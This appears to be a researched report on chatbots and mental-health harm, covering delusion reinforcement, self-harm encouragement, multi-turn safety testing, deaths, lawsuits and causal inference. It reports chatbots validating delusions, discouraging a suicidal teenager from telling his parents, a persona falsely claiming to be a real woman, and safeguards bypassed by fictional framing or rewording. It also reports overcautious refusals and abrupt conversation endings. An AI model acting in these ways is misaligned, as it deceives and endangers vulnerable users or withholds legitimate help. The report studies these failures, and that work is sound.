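The user may already have been ill before the chatbot affirmed anything. People have long worked new technology into their delusions. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later appeared in delusions too, without necessarily causing them.

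Mania can make someone sleep less, talk more and develop grand ideas. If that person spends the night typing to an agreeable chatbot, the log will show affirmation followed by increasingly wild beliefs, even if the beliefs would have grown anyway. Mehta and colleagues can't rule out that a worsening illness could drive the whole exchange, because their analysis tests only whether the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next ones. They also point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a more sceptical chatbot might not have prevented these episodes.

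The illness and the chatbot could both contribute. Two members of Dohnány's team treat patients in British mental health clinics and have seen similar spirals in people with emerging psychosis or mania. A chatbot might not start such an episode but could still make it longer or more severe.

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. The risk was higher when users were vulnerable or treated the AI as an authority. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. Some people adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated and then acted on them.

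Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instructed GPT-4 Turbo to talk with people who believed a conspiracy theory and argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. However, most people who believe conspiracy theories are not psychotic, and clinical delusions are much harder to change.

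A chatbot that responds to signs of delusion may do less to reinforce the delusion. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports conversations between chatbots and simulated users based on real people's Reddit posts. Delusional language built up much less over a conversation when the chatbot took into account how delusional the user's language had become.

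## How do chatbots come to encourage self-harm, and how often?

Most chatbots refuse when someone openly asks for help to attempt suicide or self-harm. But a chatbot can still encourage self-harm in subtler ways, for example by agreeing that nothing will ever get better, or by chatting on cheerfully after a remark that would alarm a friend. Someone who is close to hurting themselves may take the chatbot's failure to object as agreement.

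### How it happens

A sycophantic chatbot may not only accept that a user feels hopeless, as a good listener would, but also agree that their life is hopeless. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots judged possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot approved of more replies than suicide experts did, and the chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, even when the experts considered them inappropriate. The study didn't test the replies chatbots write themselves, but a chatbot that overrates warm, inappropriate replies could easily write them too.

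Role-play creates another risk, especially with companion chatbots, because a wish to leave this world can look like part of the plot. In one test, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Zuromski and colleagues think these chatbots didn't recognise the euphemism for suicide. A real teenager might use a story to express a suicidal wish she can't bring herself to state directly, and a chatbot that stays in character would then be endorsing it.

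People also hint at suicidal thoughts outside of stories. Someone may mention a serious loss and then ask a factual question whose answer could put them in danger. In a study of such messages, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time.

Hints are even harder to notice when they come in separate messages. A boy might say on Monday that he has stopped sleeping, mention on Wednesday that he has given away his guitar, and ask a question on Friday that sounds like homework. Each message looks harmless by itself. In tests that imitated how teenagers talk, chatbots struggled to connect warning signs across several messages.

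Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged this. In 2023, Microsoft found that its Bing chatbot was more likely to stray from its intended tone in long sessions, and temporarily limited their length. One likely reason is that after two hundred bleak messages, the text the model is continuing is mostly bleak, and the developer's safety instructions are a tiny part of it.

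A model can lose track of a warning much sooner than that. In another study that Zuromski and colleagues describe, researchers first stated clearly that the user was at high risk, then reworded their request. Many models ignored the opening statement, and most soon gave the information the user had originally wanted.

Some chatbots also support a user's wish to avoid other people. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, report a test in which a depressed teenager planned to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. Of the companion and emotional-support chatbots tested, 90% supported the plan. According to Zuromski and colleagues, a chatbot discouraged a 16-year-old from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts before he died by suicide.

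Clinicians usually encourage young people in this position to tell a parent or another trusted adult, though in some families that could be dangerous. An emotional bond may make the chatbot's failure more serious, because if a teenager confides only in a chatbot, nobody else knows that something is wrong.

Chatbots can also fail by being too cautious. Some refuse to answer harmless questions, such as what suicide is. In one study, only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot that abruptly ends a difficult conversation to a psychotherapist who walks out of the room. Research on psychotherapy and crisis lines suggests that sudden endings can leave people worse off, though it doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule does harm.

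Giving someone a crisis line number may not help much. In interviews, no adults who had used a chatbot during a crisis reported contacting a crisis line it had recommended, and some found the recommendation distressing. Many safety tests still count including a crisis line number as a mark of a good reply.

### Testing whole conversations

The simplest safety test grades a chatbot's reply to a single message. It can catch a chatbot that answers an openly dangerous request, but it can't show whether a chatbot would connect a hint a user gives on Monday with a question they ask on Friday, stay in character too long, or become less careful after an hour of conversation.

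Single-message tests also become less useful as models improve. According to Zuromski and colleagues, the latest models all get near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, so the scores no longer show which models are safer. Developers can also train a model on published test questions, which may raise its score without making it safer in general.

Morrin and colleagues argue that researchers should grade the whole conversation, much as medical examiners watch a trainee interview an actor from start to finish. A test of this kind usually works as follows:

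1. Researchers invent a user with a particular vulnerability and aim, such as a man with depression who plays down his symptoms.
2. They write his messages in advance, or have a second AI model play him and respond to whatever the chatbot writes.
3. The chatbot receives the whole conversation so far each time it replies.
4. Another AI model grades every reply, and people check some of its grades.
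5. The researchers examine how the grades change, including when the chatbot first does something risky and when it first offers help.

If the researchers write every message in the second step in advance, the invented user says the same things however the chatbot behaves. Such a test can show whether the chatbot's replies get worse over time, but not whether bad replies would make the user worse too.

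Psychosis-bench, one of the tests that Morrin and colleagues describe, runs for 12 turns. The grader gives each reply 0 if the chatbot refuses to help with something harmful, 1 if it helps and 2 if it actively reinforces the harm. The grader also counts offers of safety advice. SIM-VAIL combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking approval for a belief or glorifying something harmful, to make 30 scenarios of up to ten turns each.

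AI companies run such tests too. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from 40-turn conversations about self-harm and suicide. Two months later, Anthropic published only overall scores, from conversations that seem to have lasted 15 turns.

An overall score can hide the decline that these tests are meant to detect. Suppose two chatbots each give 36 good replies out of 40. One makes four scattered mistakes, while the other fails in all of its last four replies. Both score 90%, but the second has stopped protecting the user and would probably keep failing if the conversation continued.

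Even 40 turns are few compared with real cases, in which people may exchange hundreds of messages over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, also point out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They want researchers to ask real participants after a conversation how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and later how they slept.

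### Tests of models from 2024 and 2025

McBain and colleagues ran one of the largest tests with standard questions. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, consider it the most rigorous evidence of its kind. Experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times and collected 9,000 replies.

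The models did well on questions with the lowest and highest risk. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered very low-risk questions, and all three models declined to answer very high-risk ones. They hardly distinguished between the risk levels in between. Their odds of directly answering a high-risk question were not statistically different from their odds of directly answering a very low-risk one. ChatGPT and Claude also directly answered some questions about lethal means.

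The three models differed greatly in caution. Claude's odds of giving a direct answer were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT answered a given question directly half the time, Claude would do so roughly 67% of the time and Gemini roughly 8%. Gemini's caution wasn't necessarily safer, because a person who asks a reasonable question about getting help needs an answer. Companies have since replaced all three models, so these results mainly show how chatbots behaved at the time.

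For its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested ChatGPT in 2025 using accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and suicidal, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each account sent ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts in conversations of up to two hours.

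In a test of ChatGPT, 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful, according to Education Week (2025). The researchers used 60 prompts, so they must have sent each one about 20 times. About 300 of the harmful replies led to a follow-up message that encouraged more harmful behaviour.

These totals combine the results for all three teenage characters. For the character who was struggling with self-harm, Zuromski and colleagues report that 44% of replies were harmful, and some of these included practical information that could have put a real child in danger. The researchers sometimes got a harmful reply by rewording a request that ChatGPT had refused. The test shows that a determined 13-year-old could have got harmful answers from ChatGPT in mid-2025, but the 44% can't be taken as the rate in real conversations about self-harm, because the researchers chose the prompts and persisted after refusals.

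Dedicated apps did no better. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none of the 29 chatbot apps tested responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Zuromski and colleagues explain that most of the 29 did mention emergency services, but many gave inaccurate details. A reply could therefore be rated "inadequate" because it referred the user to help but gave the wrong phone number, which is a serious failure but different from encouraging suicide.

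Companion chatbots have generally performed worse than general-purpose assistants. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* tested popular chatbots of both types in simulated teenage health crises. Zuromski and colleagues report that the companions tended to do worse and referred users to help less often. In separate evaluations by Common Sense Media, companions had trouble avoiding harmful replies even when the simulated teenager stated the risk explicitly.

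Harmful replies have also appeared in real conversations with companion chatbots. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis of 35,000 Replika conversations that found emotional manipulation, verbal abuse and replies that treated self-harm as normal. The analysis does not show how often users in general encounter such replies.

Zuromski and colleagues think companions do worse because their makers design them to hold users' attention and form emotional connections, which can conflict with setting limits in a crisis. This is plausible and fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models to be warm makes them less accurate. Another possible explanation is that companion apps run on older or cheaper models. Researchers would need to test the same model with and without a companion's persona to separate the two explanations.

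### Are newer models safer?

Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots respond significantly better than earlier versions did when an invented teenager says directly that she wants to end her life. Most now tell her where to get help.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the August 2025 version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

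The update also seems to have made long conversations safer. In the 40-turn test, the August model's replies got worse as the conversation went on, while the October model's stayed more consistent. OpenAI estimates that its newer models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

These are large improvements, but whether a reply is desirable is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other on this only 71–77% of the time. The company also selected conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

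The clearest independent evidence on how a chatbot performs in 2026 comes from tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a default mode for users under 18 that OpenAI announced on 18 August. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October, rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

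Some protections worked, and the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play. But testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Tom Siegel, the head of the institute, told NPR that the team recommends teenagers don't use the product (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

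The testers also failed ChatGPT on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines, because of its responses to young people in crisis. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says the teen mode had mostly dropped the follow-up questions that keep users talking. The mode still used other language that invited users to stay, even during a crisis. OpenAI disputes the findings and argues that the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work.

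Both sides may be partly right. A chatbot can give a suicidal teenager sensible advice and a crisis number, which would satisfy OpenAI's grader, while the system that should alert a parent fails to do so. The two sides may also disagree about what a good reply looks like. In 2025, OpenAI published an example of how its model should answer a frightened user with delusional beliefs. The reply added "Let's keep talking" after suggesting a doctor, a friend and a crisis line.

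An invitation like that could keep someone safe until help arrives, since people often improve during contact with a crisis line. It could also persuade a teenager that the chatbot is all the help she needs. Which effect is more common probably depends on whether teenagers then contact anyone else, and a test with invented teenagers can't measure that.

The test therefore gives good reason not to rely on parental alerts. It is weaker evidence about how often current chatbots encourage self-harm, because an alert can fail even when the chatbot has not encouraged it. Independent tests of the newest companion apps would be more informative, given how badly earlier apps did.

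### What American teenagers report

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who run the Cyberbullying Research Center, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Nagata and colleagues report that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

It is unclear whether these percentages describe all the teenagers surveyed or only those who had used chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* says that 47.1% reported at least one of the survey's 13 harms, but describes this as a share of all the teenagers in one place and of chatbot users in another. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives it as a share of users.

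The same doubt applies to the figures on self-harm, and it makes a large difference:

| If the percentages describe | Encouraged self-harm | Encouraged suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| All teenagers surveyed | 14.7% of teenagers, or 24.4% of users | 13.0% of teenagers, or 21.6% of users |
| Only chatbot users (60.2% of the sample) | 8.8% of teenagers, or 14.7% of users | 7.8% of teenagers, or 13.0% of users |

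The second reading seems more likely, because if 47.1% of all the teenagers had experienced a harm, that would be 78% of everyone who had tried a chatbot even once or twice.

Summaries also differ on what happened to these teenagers. Nagata and colleagues write that chatbots encouraged them to self-harm, while Gallagher writes that they were "exposed to messages promoting" it. A boy whose chatbot played a self-destructive character in a horror story might report exposure even though the chatbot never encouraged him to self-harm. Teenagers may also interpret the same reply differently, and researchers can't check what the chatbot wrote without the chat records.

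Another reason for caution is that the teenagers reported far more emotional use than those in other surveys. Among users, 49.2% had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support, or about 30% of the whole sample, compared with 12% in Pew's autumn 2025 survey. Different wording could explain some of this gap, but the sample may also have included unusually keen users, or teenagers who answered carelessly or as a joke. Careless or joking answers especially distort estimates of rare experiences. If three in every hundred respondents falsely reported encouragement to self-harm, they would make up a fifth of the 14.7% who reported it.

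Boys were more likely than girls to report many of the harms, and 13-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to report several of them, including encouragement to self-harm. Heterosexual teenagers also reported more harm than others, which Hinduja and Patchin call counterintuitive because earlier research found that LGBTQ+ young people face more risk online. Boys were also more likely to use chatbots for every purpose in the survey, so they may have had more chances to receive a harmful reply. Careless answers would produce a similar pattern, since someone who ticks every box reports both more uses and more harms.

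Even if the true figure were a third of the lower estimate, about 3% of American teenagers would have had a chatbot encourage them to self-harm. The survey is therefore a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't reliably show that one teenager in seven has experienced it.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It published this widely quoted figure with two other estimates in October 2025, and doesn't seem to have updated it since. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives about 1.2 million people a week.

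| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure in the first row includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user figure leaves out. Some people belong to more than one row, but OpenAI hasn't published how many users show signs of both suicidal intent and strong attachment.

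The estimates are uncertain because, as Diel and colleagues point out, they come from OpenAI's own automated classifiers, and even a good classifier makes many mistakes when the signs it looks for are so rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide. A classifier that detects 80% of them finds 800. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, it adds 999 more. The reported rate would be 0.18% instead of 0.1%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI's estimates could also be too low, since they leave out users who only hint at their intentions or never mention them.

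Most importantly, the 0.15% figure measures distress among users, not harm by the chatbot. Many people have suicidal thoughts that AI did not cause. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a survey in which 5.2% of American adults, or about 13 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT would receive many such disclosures even if it never made anyone feel worse, and some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive.

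Estimating how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm also requires knowing how often its replies to these people go wrong. OpenAI says its updates reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in actual use, but it didn't publish the rate itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1% of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply in a given week, that would be 12,000 people; at 0.1%, it would be 1,200. Many of those replies might be clumsy or incomplete without encouraging self-harm.

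Researchers also do not know how often a bad reply changes what a person does. According to Zuromski and colleagues, no study has followed young people over time to see how talking to chatbots affects their risk of suicide or willingness to seek help. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases and ask patients to donate their chat records, which researchers could link, with consent, to hospital admissions and later self-harm.

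## What do the deaths and lawsuits show about cause?

Since 2023, relatives have blamed chatbots for a growing number of deaths. In many cases, the person who died had confided in a chatbot for weeks or months. The five cases below are among the best known. Most of the details come from families, their lawyers or journalists, and no court has tested them at trial.

### Five deaths

A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in early 2023 after six weeks of talking to Eliza, a chatbot on the companion app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow gave the chat records to journalists. Eliza reportedly encouraged his belief that he could give his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and told him they would live together in paradise. Chai's founder acknowledged the case, and the company began adding supportive text beneath conversations on dangerous subjects.

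Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months on Character.AI. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them and felt he had fallen in love with her. He left his basketball team, spent more time alone and did worse at school. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. Five days before he died, his parents took away his phone to try to help him. He found it and told the character he could come home to her, and the chatbot urged him to.

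"Come home" could have been part of the story or a reference to suicide. Chatbots often miss this kind of ambiguity in role-play. Sewell had earlier promised the same character that he would keep living so they could be together again. His attachment may have given him a reason to live and later contributed to his death.

In court, the app's maker, Character Technologies, argued that the characters' words were protected speech and that the app was a service, not a product. It also denied having a special relationship with Sewell that would oblige it to protect him. These arguments were about the company's legal responsibility, not about what had happened to him.

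Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and by November was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, presented itself as understanding him better than his family did, and discouraged him from telling them how he felt. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted.

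OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. It says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was writing about a character. OpenAI also says he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, found information elsewhere, and told ChatGPT that people close to him had ignored his cries for help.

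Both accounts may be accurate, since seven months of conversation can contain 100 referrals as well as the replies his parents quote. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a reason to doubt that ChatGPT was the only cause, but they don't show that it made no difference. A bad reply may have the most effect on someone already at high risk.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at her home in Connecticut and then himself. He called ChatGPT "Bobby", considered it his best friend and believed he would meet it again in the afterlife. In conversations he posted online, ChatGPT accepted his belief that his mother had tried to poison him and told him his risk of delusion was "near zero". Police reports of his drinking and suicide attempts go back to 2018, years before ChatGPT existed. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025. OpenAI called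 the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filing. Adams had no bond with the chatbot, so the case also shows that the person harmed need not be the user.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey, had begun having episodes of confusion when he exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he set out to visit "Billie" despite his family's efforts to stop him, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death when Reuters reported it.

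Nobody suggests that Wongbandue wanted to die, and the chain of events is easier to follow than in the other four cases. He would almost certainly not have been running for that train without the invitation. His death also shows that a chatbot can endanger an attached user without encouraging self-harm.

### What the Florida court decided

In May 2025, the court in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims against Character Technologies, its founders and Google to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could plausibly make the defendants liable. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a chatbot caused Sewell's death.

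The defendants mainly argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. The judge accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which are protected, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anyone's ideas.

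The judge also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design. Garcia complained that it didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and typing pauses. A company can be liable for a defective app design much as a carmaker can be for a defective car. American courts generally don't apply product liability to ideas or words, so a claim based only on what a character said would be much weaker.

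This distinction matters for emotional bonds because relationship-seeking behaviour is partly a design choice. But it also makes cause harder to prove. Garcia would have had to show that the chatbot's human mannerisms or the lack of an age check contributed to her son's death, not just that he had a disturbing conversation beforehand.

On the question of duty, the judge rejected the idea that the company had custody of Sewell the way a hospital has custody of a patient. But she found it plausible that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The claims against Google also survived, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and knew of the dangers.

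Garcia argued that the missing warnings were a cause of the harm because she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. The judge found this sufficient for the claim about warnings to proceed. At a trial, the defendants could have questioned whether a warning would have changed what she did.

According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, only Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, because she had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

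Critics question how much the ruling will matter in the long run. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman suggests early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's treatment of the constitutional question cursory and says courts have blocked similar claims against other media for decades.

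### Settlements and a bankruptcy

No higher court reviewed the ruling before the case ended. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with four other families in New York, Colorado and Texas, the television station KEYT reported. The Florida court then dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

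Other settlements have taken longer. In July 2026, lawyers told Colorado judges that the parties had signed agreements over alleged psychological harm to children and were waiting for the court approval required for settlements with minors, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026).

The terms of the January settlements are confidential, and the settlements are not an admission of wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the release of internal documents. The settlements are therefore poor evidence about whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

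Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company would have been losing money even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026. That is about $7 million a month, while its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

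The company now plans to sell the app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18.

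The bankruptcy court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. State attorneys general have told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The bankruptcy makes it less likely that a court will decide what Character.AI's chatbots caused. The filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Character Technologies has also asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, families with open cases generally could not sue the new owner over past harm. They would have to seek a share of whatever money remains, or pursue other defendants such as Google.

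### The cases against OpenAI

A ruling on cause now seems more likely to come from the cases against OpenAI. The Raines' lawsuit is still open, and a San Francisco court is handling similar suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expects them to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. His lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems, that ChatGPT led him into conversations about life as suffering, and that police found no family or emotional cause. If so, earlier illness is a less likely explanation for his death than in some other cases. But many people who die by suicide have no known diagnosis, so the lack of another explanation doesn't prove ChatGPT was responsible.

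The makers of other general-purpose assistants face similar claims. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide in October 2025, has sued Google. He alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan he was on a secret mission to free his conscious AI wife.

States have also begun to sue. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends.

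OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or practical tasks, and that they average less than 15 minutes a day. That average is weak evidence about the minority who talk to it for hours.

The states are relying on consumer protection laws, under which they can generally win by proving that a company misled or unfairly treated its customers. They could therefore succeed without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

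No court appears to have found a company liable for any of the deaths described here. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, written after the January settlements, reports that no court had found liability in the remaining suits against Character.AI either.

### How many deaths to expect by chance

A rough calculation shows how many ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Worldwide, roughly 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If users died at the same rate, the number of deaths would be:

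1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

That is about 2,000 deaths a week among people who had used ChatGPT recently. The figure is rough, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, wealth and country. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, the total would be 60,000 a year, and at 14 it would be 168,000.

Some of these people would have told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts, as they might have written in a diary or searched the internet. If one in ten did, relatives could find a recent conversation about suicide after 10,800 deaths a year. That is far more than the number of lawsuits, so the lawsuits alone can't show that ChatGPT users die by suicide more often than they otherwise would.

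Reported cases can't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If it raised users' risk by just 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, and nobody could detect the increase by counting reported cases. A 1% reduction would prevent about as many deaths, but there would be no lawsuits about them, and most would be missing from reported cases.

They also leave out some possible harm, since relatives may never see the conversations. One American couple learned only five months after their 29-year-old daughter's death that she had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. It had suggested she seek more help, but it couldn't alert anyone.

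If a chatbot discouraged a suicidal boy from telling his parents, that was a dangerous failure, even though the base rate of suicide means that some users will be expected to die. But he might have died even if the chatbot had answered differently.

### Cause in court and cause in science

In an American civil case about one person's death, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the death, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, so a jury could accept that a boy was already depressed and still find that a badly designed chatbot contributed to his death.

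Researchers usually ask instead whether fewer people in a group would have died if the group had used a different chatbot or none. They may be able to answer this without knowing which deaths the chatbot caused.

The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose chatbot users were 1.5 times as likely to die by suicide as they would have been without the chatbot. Of every three deaths among users, two would have happened anyway and one would be extra, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death would be one in three, or about 33%. The table applies the same calculation to other invented levels of risk, using the 108,000 expected deaths.

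| Risk compared with no chatbot | Extra deaths a year | Chance that the chatbot caused a given user's death |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 1,080 | 1% |
| 1.1 times | 10,800 | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 54,000 | 33% |
| 2 times | 108,000 | 50% |

In the third row, the chatbot would cause 54,000 deaths a year, yet no family could show from these statistics alone that it had probably caused their relative's death. They would need evidence about the individual, such as a chat record. A simple calculation like this can also miss deaths that would have happened later without the chatbot.

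Conversely, a chatbot might reduce suicide overall by comforting many people, and still give one person a reply that contributes to their death. A jury could rightly hold the company liable for that death, but the verdict would not show that chatbots increase suicide.

### What chat records can add

A complete chat record can help rule out some explanations. It can show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned suicide, whether the user already had a plan, and whether the chatbot supplied information the user didn't have. It can also show how the user responded to each reply. If someone says they want to tell their mother, the chatbot advises against it, and they drop the idea, this is better evidence of influence than a conversation that only took place on the day of the death.

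But chat logs show only part of a person's life. Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI both rely on his chats but emphasise different parts. Some of OpenAI's claims, such as that people ignored his cries for help, rest on what he told ChatGPT, and he may have left things out or misjudged how others responded. A conversation can also affect a person in ways they never mention.

Lawyers also naturally take the cases with the most disturbing conversations, so the lawsuits can't show how many people received similar replies and survived.

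### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could address this with a case-control study, which compares people who died with similar people who didn't:

1. They identify users who died by suicide from death records, and obtain their chats with the family's consent.
2. For each one, they find several living users of the same age, sex and country who had expressed equally serious suicidal thoughts and who agree to take part.
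3. Clinicians who don't know who died grade the chatbot's replies over the same length of time.
4. The researchers compare how many people in each group received harmful replies.

Suppose 30 of 200 people who died had received a harmful reply from a chatbot, compared with 60 of 800 who lived. The odds of having received one would be about 2.2 times as high among those who died (30 to 170, compared with 60 to 740). This would be worrying, but it wouldn't prove that the replies caused the deaths. People who are more determined to die may press the chatbot until it gives a harmful answer, and comparing people who wrote similar messages would only partly solve this problem.

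A randomised trial would be more convincing. A company could introduce a promising new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Because suicide is rare, the trial would need roughly 17 million people in each group for a year to have about an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in suicides. With a fall of that size, about 1,530 people would die by suicide in the group without the safeguard and 1,380 in the group with it.

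Thirty-four million people is less than 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so the trial's size isn't the main obstacle. The researchers would need to link accounts to death records in many countries without exposing what people had written. Delaying a safeguard for a year would also be hard to justify if there was already good reason to think it worked. A three-month delay would be easier to defend but would require about four times as many people. Also counting hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide, would allow a smaller trial.

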